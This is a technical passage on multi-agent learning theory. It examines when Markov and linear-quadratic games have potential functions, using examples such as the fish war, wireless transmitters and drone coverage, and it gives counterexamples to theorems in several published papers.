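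Separate gradient learners still converge in this game. Agent 2's gradients in u and v are −(1 + p₂)p and −(1 + p₂)(1 − p), so neither probability ever rises. Neither do q and p₂. Agent 2 has no reason to keep its promise in the last round, so agent 1's incentive to cooperate in round 1 eventually disappears and play ends in mutual defection. A game that fails the test lacks the guarantee that a potential provides, but its learners may converge for other reasons.

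Agent 2 can react within a single round if it sees agent 1's action before choosing its own. With u and v again the probabilities that it cooperates after cooperation and after defection,

J_1 = 3pu + (1 − p)(1 + 4v) and J_2 = p(5 − 2u) + (1 − p)(1 − v).

The mixed derivatives in p and u are 3 and −2, so the gap is 5 again. Giving both agents the same reward, such as the sum of the two payoffs, removes the gap in both versions of the game, because J_1 and J_2 are then the same function and have the same derivatives.

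Letting policies depend on extra information preserves a potential if no agent can influence that information. Suppose both agents see a coin toss before a single round and can cooperate with different probabilities after heads and after tails. Each agent's return is then an average of its one-round returns after heads and after tails, and the same average of the two one-round potentials is a potential for the game.

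### Open loop and closed loop

An *open-loop* strategy fixes an agent's sequence of actions in advance, while a *closed-loop* policy chooses each action from the observed state. *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (Valcarcel Macua, Zazo and Zazo, 2018) describes an open-loop equilibrium as a set of trajectories and a closed-loop equilibrium as a set of trees, which branch because each agent has to consider how the others would respond if it left the expected path. Without randomness, both kinds of solution can achieve the same value for a single decision-maker, but in games the equilibria generally differ. Open-loop strategies also cannot adapt to random events, so they are unlikely to be optimal in a random environment.

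Linear-quadratic games, in which the state changes linearly and costs are quadratic, show how much the choice of policies matters. Suppose two agents push a shared number x towards zero, with x_{t+1} = x_t + a_{1,t} + a_{2,t}. Each agent's cost at each step is x_t² plus the square of its own action, and each tries to minimise its total cost. Agent 1's total cost minus agent 2's is then the sum of agent 1's squared actions minus the sum of agent 2's.

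In open loop, each of those sums depends on only one agent's choices, so the game passes the test. With linear feedback, a_{i,t} = −K_{i,t} x_t, agent 1's effort cost at step t becomes K_{1,t}² x_t², and x_t depends on what agent 2 did earlier. Agent 2 can therefore make agent 1 work harder later, and that extra effort counts only in agent 1's cost. If the agents act at steps 0 and 1, the mixed derivative of the cost difference in K_{1,1} and K_{2,0} is −4K_{1,1} E[x_1 x_0], which is generally not zero.

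Hosseinirad, Salizzoni and colleagues (2023) prove in *On Linear Quadratic Potential Games* that when two agents share a one-dimensional state and use full-state feedback, the game has a potential only if their costs are identical at every step after the first. The condition on the first step is looser because no agent has moved the state yet. The paper also corrects two earlier papers that treated games with shared state costs and private effort costs as potential games under full-state feedback, when those games have a potential only in open loop. Guo and Zhang similarly conclude that in more dimensions, if each agent alone can steer the entire state, a linear-quadratic game with full-state feedback is a Markov potential game only when all costs are identical.

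Valcarcel Macua and colleagues draw the same distinction for more general rewards. Both of their conditions require each reward to be a common term plus a leftover. In closed loop, the leftover must also stay the same on average under changes to the parts of the state that the agent's own policy or reward depends on. A game that has a potential in open loop can therefore lose it when the agents start to observe the state.

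Adding players does not necessarily bring a game closer to being a potential game. In an α-potential game, changes in one function match every agent's change in return to within α. *An α-potential game framework for N-player dynamic games* (Guo, Li and Zhang, 2024) shows that α depends partly on which strategies the players may use. If the players affect one another only through population averages and use open-loop controls, α shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of players.

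*Closed-loop α-Potential Stochastic Differential Games via a BSDE Approach* (Li and Zhang, 2026) bounds α for closed-loop policies by tracing how one player's control affects the state and how the state then affects another player's control. The bound contains terms from this feedback that need not shrink as the number of agents N grows. A rough count suggests why. One agent moves the population average by about 1/N, so each of the others changes its effort by about 1/N, and these roughly N changes add up to an amount that does not shrink. Because the result is only an upper bound, the true mismatch could still vanish in a particular game.

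### Policies that depend only on an agent's own state

Transitions are *decoupled* if each agent's part of the state responds only to that agent's own actions. If each agent's policy also depends only on its own part of the state, agents can't react to one another, because no agent can change what another observes. Suppose each agent in the linear-quadratic example has its own number x_i and acts on that number alone. Agent 1's effort again depends only on agent 1's policy, so the separate effort penalties no longer matter.

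Hosseinirad and colleagues show that such a game passes if the two agents in each pair assign the same cost to the terms that involve both of their states or both of their actions. Vehicles in formation can meet this condition when the two vehicles in each pair give the same weight to errors in the distance between them, even if they weight their own energy use differently.

A wireless network studied by Valcarcel Macua and colleagues works in a similar way. Four users each choose a transmission power at every step. Transmitting drains a user's battery and interferes with the others' signals. Each user earns log(1 + own/(1 + others)), where "own" and "others" are received signal strengths, plus a bonus for remaining charge. The logarithm equals log(1 + total) − log(1 + others). The first term is common to all users, and the second does not depend on the user's own power. Since each policy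 depends only on that user's battery, no user can influence the others' power, and the game passes the test. If every policy depended on all the batteries, one user's transmissions would lower its charge, the others could respond, and that user could therefore affect log(1 + others).

Even if each agent's policy depends only on its own state, the states can still prevent the game from having a potential. Guo and Zhang point out that a potential for the current actions in every state isn't enough even in games with decoupled transitions, so they treat each agent's state as an additional action when they look for φ. In the loading-bay example, robot 1's reward is 1 only if it is at the bay and robot 2 sends a parcel. If we count being at the bay as one of robot 1's actions, the game in round 2 has no potential, because robot 2's choice affects how much robot 1 gains from being there, but robot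 2 earns nothing either way.

Valcarcel Macua and colleagues show in a corollary that a game with identical rewards has a potential whatever its policies depend on. They write at one point that a closed-loop game has a potential if and only if the agents' policies depend on separate parts of the state, but their theorem is less restrictive than that.

Mguni (2020), in *Stochastic Potential Games*, objects that policies based on separate parts of the state let agents respond to only a few of the others. The paper instead assumes a potential for the rewards in each state and tries to extend it to the whole game, with policies that can all depend on the same state. But an assumption about the rewards in each state is not sufficient. In the two-round prisoner's dilemma, let the state be agent 1's previous action. The agents then face the same payoffs and the same φ in every state, yet the game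 fails the test when policies depend on the state. It fails because transitions depend on actions, and Leonardos and colleagues give the same explanation for the failures in their own examples.

### Policies that depend on other agents' actions

Some recent work on cooperative agents uses policies that depend on teammates' actions. This dependence can help the agents coordinate, and it does not affect the test as long as they all receive the same reward.

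*Action-Graph Policies* (2026) gives a one-step example in which exactly one of several agents should act, and each should be equally likely to be the one. If two agents choose independently, the closest match is for each to act with probability one half, but then exactly one acts only half the time. If agent 2 sees agent 1's choice and does the opposite, exactly one acts every time. Independent agents could also succeed every time if agent 1 always acted and agent 2 never did, but then they would not share the task equally.

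Conditioning on other agents' actions can also eliminate poor equilibria. Suppose two agents both earn 10 if they go left together, 5 if they go right together and 0 otherwise. Going right together is a Nash equilibrium, since neither agent gains by switching alone. But if agent 2 sees agent 1's choice and copies it, agent 1 can raise the common reward from 5 to 10 by going left. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the actions an agent observes as part of the state and defines a stronger kind of local optimality. Every deterministic policy that meets this stronger condition is a Nash equilibrium of the cooperative task, but some deterministic Nash equilibria do not meet it.

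*Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026) uses a shared signal instead. A leader chooses the signal, and the agents then choose their actions independently given that signal, which helps them settle on the same equilibrium. The paper also states that in games with a common payoff, every Nash equilibrium maximises that payoff if best responses are unique. The left-right game is a counterexample. Each agent's only best response is to copy the other, so going right together is a Nash equilibrium even though it earns just 5.

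With separate rewards, conditioning on others' actions can remove a potential but also support cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, can keep cooperation stable. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies a population of selfish learners who adjust reactive strategies like these by gradient ascent. A reactive strategy specifies how likely a player is to cooperate after each of the other player's possible moves, like u and v above. The paper notes that earlier theory on learning in repeated games often describes each player by a single probability of cooperating.

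In the prisoner's dilemma, the gap caused by reactive policies grows with the length of the game. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability p in every round of an endless game, while agent 2 cooperates with probability u or v depending on agent 1's last move. With γ = 0.9, the gap in p and u is 5(0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45. The game also fails the test for any larger class that contains these policies. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) uses such a class, in which a strategy consists of five probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Its learners compare their current strategy with a nearby alternative at each step.

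Memory also changes how learning behaves in games that have no potential even without it. *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium* (2023) extends gradient ascent and a related learning rule to players who remember several past rounds, and uses matching pennies as an illustration. Learning moves away from the Nash equilibrium, and its path depends sensitively on the starting point, much as in a chaotic system. By contrast, *Memory Asymmetry Creates Heteroclinic Orbits to Nash Equilibrium in Learning* (2023) finds paths that lead to equilibrium in two-action zero-sum games when one player remembers more than the other. Memory is the reason the prisoner's dilemma lacks a potential, but matching pennies fails the test even in a single round.

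## Testing games with continuous states and parametric policies

When the state is continuous and a neural network chooses the actions, we can rarely write out every return and differentiate it, as we have so far. Each return averages over infinitely many state paths, so it seldom has a formula. The rewards usually do have formulas, because someone designed or modelled them. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues therefore look for conditions on the rewards that guarantee a potential for the returns. Their two theorems apply to any smooth family of policies, but each needs a repair before we can rely on it.

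### Matching gradients over the whole state

Put the policies into the rewards, so that r_i becomes a function of the state x and of all parameters θ. Suppose that some function φ(x, θ) satisfies, for every agent i,

∇_x r_i = ∇_x φ and ∇_{θ_i} r_i = ∇_{θ_i} φ.

If the rewards contain noise, the equations only have to hold on average. The difference r_i − φ then changes neither with the state nor with agent i's parameters, so it is some function c_i(θ_-i). Summing over a run of play gives

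J_i(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t φ(x_t, θ) ] + c_i(θ_-i)/(1 − γ),

which is a potential plus a residual term. The argument never uses the transitions. The leftover has the same value in every state, so it doesn't matter who moves the state.

The paper's proof compares optimality conditions instead. In each agent's problem, a multiplier, or shadow price, measures what a small change in the next state is worth to that agent. When the gradients match, these shadow prices are the same as in the single problem of maximising the discounted sum of φ. A solution of that problem is therefore a Nash equilibrium, although the game can have other equilibria. The solution is still an equilibrium under joint constraints, such as a limit on the agents' total pollution, because any permitted change that raised one agent's return would also raise the discounted sum of φ.

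The theorem needs the repair because its conditions use second derivatives of the rewards, and differentiating twice removes constant slopes. For example, let r_1 = x and r_2 = −x, let both agents always play fixed actions θ_1 and θ_2 between 0 and 1, and let the next state be θ_1θ_2. All second derivatives of the rewards are zero, so the theorem's conditions hold. But with γ = 0.9, J_1 = x_0 + 9θ_1θ_2 and J_2 = −J_1, so the mixed derivatives of the returns are 9 and −9, and no potential exists. One of the printed conditions also compares derivatives in different agents' parameters, so even a game with a common reward can violate it. The gradient equations above, on which the proof rests, have neither problem. They correctly rule out a potential in the example, because the slopes in x are 1 and −1.

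### The fish war

Levhari and Mirman's fish war, an economic model from 1980, satisfies the gradient equations. Several countries fish from one stock x. Each year country k catches a share w_k of the stock and earns log(w_k x). The remaining fish grow into next year's stock, (x(1 − Σ_j w_j))^a, with a between 0 and 1. Since log(w_k x) = log w_k + log x, every country's reward has slope 1/x in the stock and 1/w_k in its own share. The function

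φ = log x + Σ_j log w_j

has the same slopes, so the game has a potential. This is so even though every policy reads the same stock and every country can move it. If country 1 catches more this year, country 2 catches less next year, but that loss is part of log x, which all the rewards contain equally. With two countries, the rest of country 1's reward is −log w_2, whatever the stock.

In this game we can also calculate the returns, because the logarithm of the stock follows a linear rule. With two countries, a = 0.5 and γ = 0.9,

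J_k = 10 log w_k + 8.18 log(1 − w_1 − w_2) + 1.82 log x_0.

Setting each country's own derivative to zero gives a share of 35.5 per cent each, which matches the paper's general formula for N countries, (1 − aγ)/(aγ + N(1 − aγ)). The sum of the two returns is highest at 27.5 per cent each. Climbing the potential leads to overfishing because the potential contains the term for the remaining stock once, while the sum of the returns contains it twice. In the long run the stock settles at 1 − w_1 − w_2, which is 0.29 in equilibrium and 0.45 at the joint optimum. Each country would catch about 20 per cent more fish if both took the smaller share.

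Economists traditionally solve such a game by guessing the form of the policies and checking whether it satisfies every agent's optimality conditions, which fails if the guess is wrong. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues instead choose a family of policies first, solve the single problem with φ as the reward, and get the same shares. They see the freedom to choose other families as an advantage, and they expect richer families to come closer to the exact equilibrium. But a φ that works for one family may not work for a richer one.

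Suppose each country catches w_k x^(b_k), so that it can respond more or less than proportionally to the stock. The old family is the special case b_k = 1. The rewards are now log w_k + b_k log x, with slopes b_1/x and b_2/x in the stock, and no φ can match both unless b_1 = b_2. If L is the discounted sum of log x over a run of play, then

J_1 − J_2 = 10(log w_1 − log w_2) + (b_1 − b_2)L,

and L depends on all four parameters. The mixed derivative of this difference in b_1 and w_2, at b_1 = b_2 = 1, is ∂L/∂w_2 = −8.18/(1 − w_1 − w_2). At the equilibrium shares this is about −28, so one extra parameter per country destroys the potential.

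Taking 35.5 per cent each is still an equilibrium in the larger family, because the best rule of any form against a country that always takes a fixed share is again a fixed share. But the two countries' gradients are no longer gradients of one function, so following them is not guaranteed to increase any shared function.

### Splitting each reward by inspection

Many useful games violate the gradient equations because an agent has no interest in some parts of the state. A wireless user gains nothing from another user's full battery, for example, so its reward has slope zero there, while a function that serves all users must have a positive slope. The second theorem of Valcarcel Macua and colleagues is meant for such games. It leads to a procedure that needs no integrals and no returns:

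1. For each agent, list the components of the state that its policy reads and those that its reward reads directly. Influence through another agent's policy doesn't count. Together these are the agent's own components.
2. Write each reward as r_i = φ + u_i, where φ is the same for all agents and u_i contains neither agent i's own components nor its parameters.
3. Check that the average gradient of u_i with respect to agent i's own components is zero.

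The last step is needed because agents' lists can overlap. The term u_i may contain agent j's action, and agent j's policy may depend on a component that is also on agent i's list.

According to the theorem, a game has a potential if and only if such a split exists, and the potential is the discounted sum of φ. The paper gives three cases in which the final check succeeds: all agents have the same reward, so u_i is zero; the leftover depends on the other agents' parameters but not on the state, as in the fish war; or no two agents share any component.

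### Four radio transmitters

The paper's main example, the four battery-powered transmitters from the previous section, is of this last type. If a_j is user j's power, x_j its battery level, g_j the random strength of its channel and α the value of remaining charge, the common part of every reward is

φ = log(1 + Σ_j g_j a_j) + αΣ_j x_j.

The leftover for user k is −log(1 + Σ_{j≠k} g_j a_j) − αΣ_{j≠k} x_j, which contains only the other users' powers and batteries.

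Valcarcel Macua and colleagues used φ as the reward for a single learner. The users' base channel strengths were 2.019, 1.002, 0.514 and 0.308, and a random factor between 0.5 and 1 weakened each channel at every step. Another random factor, between 0.7 and 1.3, determined how much charge a transmission used.

For comparison, the researchers drew 100 random sequences of 100 steps. They averaged the sequences into one problem without randomness and solved it with a convex optimiser, which gave 33.19 as an estimate of the best possible value. They also solved each sequence separately, which gave 34.90 on average. This average estimates an upper bound, because the optimiser is given the channel variations in advance and a real user doesn't know them.

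The learner was trust region policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. It was not given the reward or transition functions in advance. It trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons on batches of 4,000 simulated steps. After 400 iterations it reached 32.34, which is 97.4 per cent of the estimated optimum and 92.7 per cent of the upper bound.

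These numbers also limit how much any user could gain by deviating, because a user that raised its own return would raise the potential by the same amount, and the potential cannot exceed the upper bound. If 34.90 is accurate, no user can gain more than 2.56. This reasoning assumes that each user's policy depends only on its own battery, but the paper describes one network whose actions are a function of the whole state. The experiment shows that a general-purpose algorithm can come close to maximising φ, but it doesn't test separate learning, since one learner controlled all four users.

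The previous section explained why the potential disappears if users can read one another's batteries. As an example, suppose there are two users with full batteries of size 1, channels of strength 1 and two rounds without discounting. User 1 transmits with power p in the first round, which leaves it with a charge of 1 − p, and with a fixed power in the second. User 2 always transmits with k times user 1's charge. In the second round, user 1's reward contains the interference term −log(1 + k(1 − p)), which user 2's reward lacks. The two rewards share all other terms that contain both p and k, so their mixed derivatives in p and k differ by 1/(1 + k(1 − p))², or 0.64 at p = k = 0.5. If user 2 instead transmits with k times its own charge, p drops out of the interference term and the mixed derivatives are equal.

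### Who moves the state

The separation theorem has a flaw, because it places no condition on the transitions. Consider two agents and a state x_2, with all values between 0 and 1. Agent 1 always plays the fixed action a_1 = w_1, and agent 2 plays a_2 = w_2 x_2. The rewards and the transition are

r_1 = a_2, r_2 = −(a_2 − x_2)², next x_2 = a_1.

Agent 1 wants agent 2 to play high actions, agent 2 wants its action to match its state, and agent 1 sets that state.

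The procedure detects no problem. Agent 1's policy and reward do not depend directly on any component of the state, and agent 2's depend on x_2, so the agents share no component. If we take φ = −(a_2 − x_2)² and u_2 = 0, then u_1 = a_2 + (a_2 − x_2)². This contains only agent 2's state and action, so all the written conditions hold.

From the second step on, x_2 equals w_1. With γ = 0.9 and a starting state x_0, the returns are

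J_1 = w_2 x_0 + 9w_1w_2 and J_2 = −(1 − w_2)²(x_0² + 9w_1²).

The mixed derivatives are 9 for J_1 and 36w_1(1 − w_2) for J_2. At w_2 = 1 they are 9 and 0, so the game has no potential. They are equal at w_1 = w_2 = 1/2, so checking only that point would not reveal the mismatch.

The single problem gives wrong answers here too. The discounted sum of φ reaches its maximum, zero, whenever w_2 = 1, whatever agent 1 does. One solution is therefore w_1 = 0 and w_2 = 1. But agent 1 could then gain 9 by switching to w_1 = 1, so this solution is not an equilibrium, although the theorem implies that it should be.

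The example meets all four of the paper's assumptions. The sets of states and parameters are nonempty and convex, the rewards are twice continuously differentiable, and the transition function and constraints are smooth and regular. The assumption that guarantees a solution to the single problem requires rewards that are bounded above and have bounded level sets, and it holds because every value lies between 0 and 1. None of the four assumptions concerns which agent moves which component.

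The proof has a gap because it matches the slopes of r_i and φ only in agent i's own components. That is enough if agent i cannot affect the other components, because their shadow prices then don't influence its decisions. In the example, however, agent 1 affects x_2. At w_2 = 1, an extra unit of x_2 is worth 1 to agent 1 in the step where it occurs, but it is worth nothing in the single problem.

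A game in which no two agents share a component therefore also needs decoupled transitions, which remove both influences on the residual term described in the previous section. The transmitters satisfy this condition because only a user's own transmissions drain its battery. Games don't need decoupled transitions when the rewards are identical or the leftover depends only on parameters, because the state then has no effect on the leftover.

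The converse half of the theorem also fails, so a failed split does not prove that a game has no potential. Let both agents play fixed actions again, with r_1 = 0.9a_1a_2 − x, r_2 = 0, next x = a_1a_2 and γ = 0.9. The discounted −x term in each step after the first cancels the 0.9a_1a_2 that agent 1 received in the step before. The returns are therefore J_1 = −x_0 and J_2 = 0, and any constant is a potential. But the rewards have no split, because r_1 − r_2 contains the product a_1a_2, which cannot come from the difference between a term free of a_1 and a term free of a_2.

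*Learning Closed-Loop Parametric Nash Equilibria of Multi-Agent Collaborative Field Coverage* (Chen and Paternain, 2025) applies the theorem by inspection in the same way. In its game, drones with downward-facing cameras try to cover a set of targets. Each drone's reward is the area it sees minus its overlap with every other drone's view. The common function is the sum of the areas the drones see minus the overlap of each pair, counted once. Subtracting a drone's reward from this function leaves terms that depend only on the other drones' positions.

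Each drone moves only itself, so the transitions are decoupled, but Chen and Paternain define the game with policies that depend on the positions of all drones. With two drones, the overlap cancels in J_1 − J_2, leaving the discounted sum of the area drone 1 sees minus the area drone 2 sees. If drone 2 reacts to drone 1's position, the area drone 2 sees depends on both policies, and the game can fail the test. The game passes if each drone's policy depends only on its own position.

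The simulations used two drones on a grid of 7 × 7 × 4 metres and four on a grid of 9 × 9 × 4 metres. One learner chose the joint action, with the common function as its reward. For two drones, training was more than ten times faster than with an earlier method, which computes a correlated equilibrium and took over 120 seconds per episode with more than two drones. Training is faster because the learner solves one maximisation problem instead of a game. It would be just as fast if the common function were not a potential, so the speedup is not evidence that the resulting policies are an equilibrium.

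### Agents with separate states

Guo and Zhang prove a version of the separation result that includes the missing condition. In their *distributed games*, transitions are decoupled and each agent's policy depends only on its own state and the time, but rewards may depend on everyone's states and actions. If each agent's reward is a shared function φ plus a term that depends only on the other agents' states and actions, then the expected total of φ over the run is a potential for the game from every starting state. This is because the other agents' states and actions depend only on those agents' policies, so an agent can't change the expected total of its extra term by changing its own policy.

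The result doesn't require smooth policies, and the agents may have different dynamics, action sets and preferences. Guo and Zhang's example is a moving crowd. Each person has private preferences about where to be and how fast to walk, and also receives a penalty that depends on the distance to each other person. The game passes the test if the two people in each pair receive the same penalty for their distance.

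Guo and Zhang count each agent's state among its actions when they look for φ. If the rewards are smooth, the test requires r_i and r_j, for every pair of agents i and j, to have the same mixed second derivative in any variable of agent i (state or action) and any variable of agent j. Small games show which failures a test on actions alone would miss. Suppose each agent's next state is its own action, both agents play fixed actions, agent 2 always earns 0 and γ = 0.9.

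| Agent 1's reward | Where the rewards' mixed derivatives differ | Gap in the returns' mixed derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| a_1 a_2 | action and action | 10 |
| x_1 a_2 | state and action | 9 |
| x_1 x_2 | state and state | 9 |

A test that varies only actions finds only the game in the first row. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, discussed in earlier sections, uses the same enlarged condition without derivatives. It requires the step-by-step potential to change by the same amount as an agent's reward when that agent's state and action change together.

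The enlarged test still doesn't check the transitions. In the game where agent 1 sets agent 2's state, no reward contains a product of one agent's variable and the other's, so all the mixed derivatives are zero and the rewards pass the test. The failure comes only from the transition x_2 = a_1.

Full decoupling is sufficient but not necessary. Liu and colleagues report that a 2025 paper by Brock and colleagues lets agents share components of the state, provided that changes in one agent's state and action do not affect the distribution of the other agents' next states. The fish war does not meet this condition, but it has a potential for a different reason.

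### Linear-quadratic games

For linear-quadratic games, Guo and Zhang turn the test into a system of ordinary differential equations. Each agent's policy multiplies the full state by a matrix of gains that can vary over time. Agent j's actions enter the state equation through a matrix B_j, whose columns are the directions in which agent j can push the state.

The test considers a small change in agent i's gains. The matrix M_i describes how this change affects agent i's cost at every state, and M_j describes how it affects agent j's cost. The game passes if and only if (M_i − M_j)B_j = 0 for every pair of agents and all policies, and both agents in each pair assign the same cost to the product of their actions. Agent i's policy may therefore affect the two costs differently, but only in ways that agent j's actions cannot influence.

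If B_j has full row rank, agent j can push the state in every direction by itself, so M_i and M_j must be equal. When this rank condition holds for all agents at all times, the result from the previous section follows, and the game passes only if all costs are identical. The paper's explanation is that an agent who can steer the whole system, whatever the others do, is strongly coupled to all of them.

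This extends the one-dimensional result of Hosseinirad and colleagues, but without their exception for the first step, because that step has no length in continuous time. They expect that adding dimensions will not generally loosen the conditions, but note that some games with different costs might meet them if the agents cannot push the state in every direction.

The rank condition requires each agent to have at least as many controls as the state has dimensions. Two vehicles that each control their own position violate it, because neither can move the other. For such games, the natural policies are those that depend only on the agent's own state, and the weaker conditions on costs from the previous section apply.

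Hosseinirad and colleagues also give an economic example. Each firm decides how much of its stored product to sell in each period, and the price falls with total sales. Every firm's sales lower the price at the same rate, so the two firms in each pair have the same cross term, and the game passes the test if each firm's decisions depend only on its own stock. The firms may have different targets for their final stocks.

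Plank and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games*, prove a similar result in continuous time with random noise. Each agent may use any policy, linear or not, that depends only on its own state. The game has a potential if, for every pair of agents, the product of their states has the same weight in both agents' costs. If the weights differ, the sum of an agent's differences with the others helps to bound how far the game is from having a potential.

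The potential is easy to write down, but minimising it may have no solution, even when no agent's cost can be negative. Suppose agent 1's cost is (x_1 + 2x_2)² and agent 2's is (2x_1 + x_2)². Both contain the cross term 4x_1x_2, so the game passes the test, and the potential's running cost is x_1² + 4x_1x_2 + x_2². This equals −2 at x_1 = 1, x_2 = −1. Hosseinirad and colleagues state that the matrix of such a potential is always positive semidefinite, meaning that the running cost is never negative, and they use this to prove that an equilibrium exists. The example contradicts that step. Plank and Zhang instead explicitly assume that the matrix is positive semidefinite, which is true, for instance, when the agents' costs are the squared distances between them with nonnegative weights.

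Own-state policies also weaken the interaction between the agents. If the starting states and the noise are independent, the average of x_1x_2 is the product of the two averages, so agents whose rewards contain such products affect one another only through their average paths. In the equilibrium that Plank and Zhang construct, each agent's action is proportional to its state's deviation from its average, plus a term that depends only on time. Hosseinirad and colleagues study policies without that extra term and find that an agent's best policy depends on the others only if the agents' starting states are correlated. Otherwise each agent can ignore the others and solve its own control problem, so the game has a potential trivially.

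## Testing finite Markov games state by state

When a game has finitely many states and actions, the rewards in each state form a payoff table, which defines that state's stage game. Checking a table for a potential is easy. Checking the returns is harder, because each one depends on the policies in every state that play might reach. Checking only the tables can give the wrong answer, as three small games from Leonardos and colleagues show. Two of them have a potential in every state but none for the returns, and the third has a potential for the returns although one of its stage games has none.

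The shortcut fails because one agent's choice in one state can affect how much another agent's choice in a different state matters. With two agents and S states, the full symmetry test covers all S² pairings of a state for agent 1's policy with a state for agent 2's. The tables cover only the S pairs in which both states are the same, and they omit what happens after the current step.

### Competing over the next state

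In the first game, agents A and B move between states 0 and 1. A receives 2 and B receives 0 in state 0, while A receives 0 and B receives 2 in state 1. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, and the state changes only if their choices differ. The current rewards depend only on the state, so a constant function is a potential for every stage game.

But A wants to be in state 0 and B wants to be in state 1, so in state 0 A wants their choices to match and B wants them to differ. The agents are therefore playing matching pennies over the next state. Their rewards add up to 2 at every step, so with γ = 0.9 their returns add up to 20.

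Suppose play starts in state 0 and both agents toss fair coins whenever they are in state 1. If their choices in state 0 match, play stays there, and the returns are 20 for A and 0 for B. If the choices differ, the returns are about 7.6 for A and 12.4 for B. Starting from a match, B gains about 12.4 by switching, and A then gains about 12.4 by switching to restore the match. Repeating these two moves returns both agents to their original choices. Every move in this cycle raises the mover's return, so the game does not even have an ordinal potential.

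Leonardos and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a theorem that every Markov potential game has an equilibrium in which no agent randomises. The proof starts at a global maximum of the potential, which is an equilibrium. With the other policies fixed, any agent i that randomises there faces a single-agent decision problem, which always has an optimal policy without randomness. Switching to that policy cannot change agent i's return, which was already the best it could get, so it cannot change the potential either. The new policies still maximise the potential, so we can repeat the step for the next agent.

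The two-state game has no such equilibrium. If A doesn't randomise, B can always choose the action that makes the next state 1. But A could then gain by changing its action in state 1, which would send play to state 0.

This game is also a counterexample to a condition in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, which states that a game is a Markov potential game if each reward is a shared term plus a private term that depends only on the state and the agent's own action. The game meets this condition, with a shared term of zero and private terms that depend only on the state. The condition works in one-step games, or when actions don't affect transitions, because we can then add all the private terms to the potential. When an agent's action affects transitions, it also changes the other agents' later private terms.

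### When the policies determine how long a game lasts

The agents in the second game mostly want the same thing. In the opening state they play a version of the battle of the sexes, in which both want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

| A plays | B plays | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Stage potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −5 | −4 | −6 |
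| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

If A and B both play 0, they stay in the opening state and play again. After any other outcome, they move to a state where both receive 0 forever. If A plays 0 with probability p and B with probability q, the expected discounted number of rounds in the opening state is 1/(1 − γpq). Each agent's expected return is its expected payoff from one round multiplied by this number.

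Subtracting the stage potential from the payoffs leaves 2q − 1 for A and 2 − 4p for B. In a single round, neither leftover depends on the agent's own policy. In the full game, A's leftover becomes

(2q − 1)/(1 − γpq),

which contains p, because A's policy helps to determine how long the game lasts. The difference between the two agents' leftovers is (4p + 2q − 3)/(1 − γpq). Its mixed derivative at p = q = 0 is −3γ, so the returns fail the symmetry test.

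Going around the four outcomes with γ = 0.9 also shows the failure. If both always play 0, A gets 50 and B gets 20. If B switches to 1, it loses 22. A then gains 2 by switching to 1, B loses 8 by switching back to 0, and A gains 55 by switching back to 0. These changes add up to 27. In a single round, they would be −4, 2, −8 and 10, which add up to 0.

Leonardos and colleagues point out that the stage potential is still an ordinal potential for this game, but this depends on a coincidence in the payoffs. A's return rises with p exactly when (6q − 1)(2 − γq) is positive, and the stage potential rises with p exactly when 6q − 1 is positive. The signs agree because A's expected payoff is 0 at q = 1/6, where A is indifferent between its two actions, so the length of the game doesn't matter to A there.

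Adding 1 to all of A's payoffs in the opening state leaves the stage-game incentives and potential unchanged, but it makes a longer game more valuable to A. At q = 0.16, A then gains by raising p while the stage potential falls. Two Markov games can therefore have the same transitions and the same potential in every state, yet the stage potential can track incentives in only one of them.

### A stage game without a potential

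In state s_0 of the third game, the agents play matching pennies, so one wins 1 and the other loses 1. They then move to an intermediate state, where they have no choice to make and each receives the reward the other has just received, divided by γ. From there they move to state s_1, where they play an ordinary potential game. After each round in s_1, they return to s_0 with probability p_0 and otherwise stay in s_1.

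Testing each state separately would reject this game, because matching pennies has no potential. But an agent that wins 1 in s_0 loses 1/γ one step later, which is worth −1 when discounted back to s_0, so the two rewards always cancel. If p_0 is fixed, the agents can influence their returns only through their choices in s_1, and nothing they do changes how often they visit s_1. The returns therefore have a potential, which is the stage potential of s_1 multiplied by the expected discounted number of visits to s_1 (about 5.4 when γ = 0.9, p_0 = 0.5 and play starts in s_1). If p_0 depends on the agents' actions, the number of visits depends on their policies, as in the battle of the sexes, and Leonardos and colleagues leave open whether a potential exists.

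They also describe a version that depends on what the agents can observe. The agents play matching pennies with the roles reversed in the intermediate state, instead of having no choice there, but that state looks the same to them as s_0. A policy then has to use the same probabilities in both states, so the expected rewards still cancel, and the game has a potential when play starts in s_0 or s_1. If the agents could tell the two states apart, they could play differently in each, and the game would no longer have a potential.

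### Two conditions that rescue the stage test

Leonardos and colleagues prove that stage potentials lead to a potential for the returns under either of two extra conditions.

The simpler condition is that transitions do not depend on actions. If policies also depend only on the state, an agent cannot change its own residual term, so the discounted sum of φ is a potential.

Under this condition, the state-by-state test is exact. Let w(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s. Each player's return is then the sum over states of w(s) times that player's expected reward in s. Because w(s) does not depend on the policies, the mixed derivatives of the returns match from every starting state if and only if they match in every stage game.

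Mguni, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Games with Potentials*, object that this condition removes planning from the game. They are right, because an agent that can't influence later states can treat each state as a separate one-step problem. The condition also excludes agents that remember past actions, because their memories are part of the state and actions change them.

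The other condition allows any transitions and concerns u_i, the part of agent i's reward that φ leaves out. In each state, the expected discounted sum of u_i must have the same derivative with respect to the probability of each of agent i's actions. Because the probabilities add up to one, raising one means lowering others by the same total, so the effects cancel and agent i's policy has no effect on the sum.

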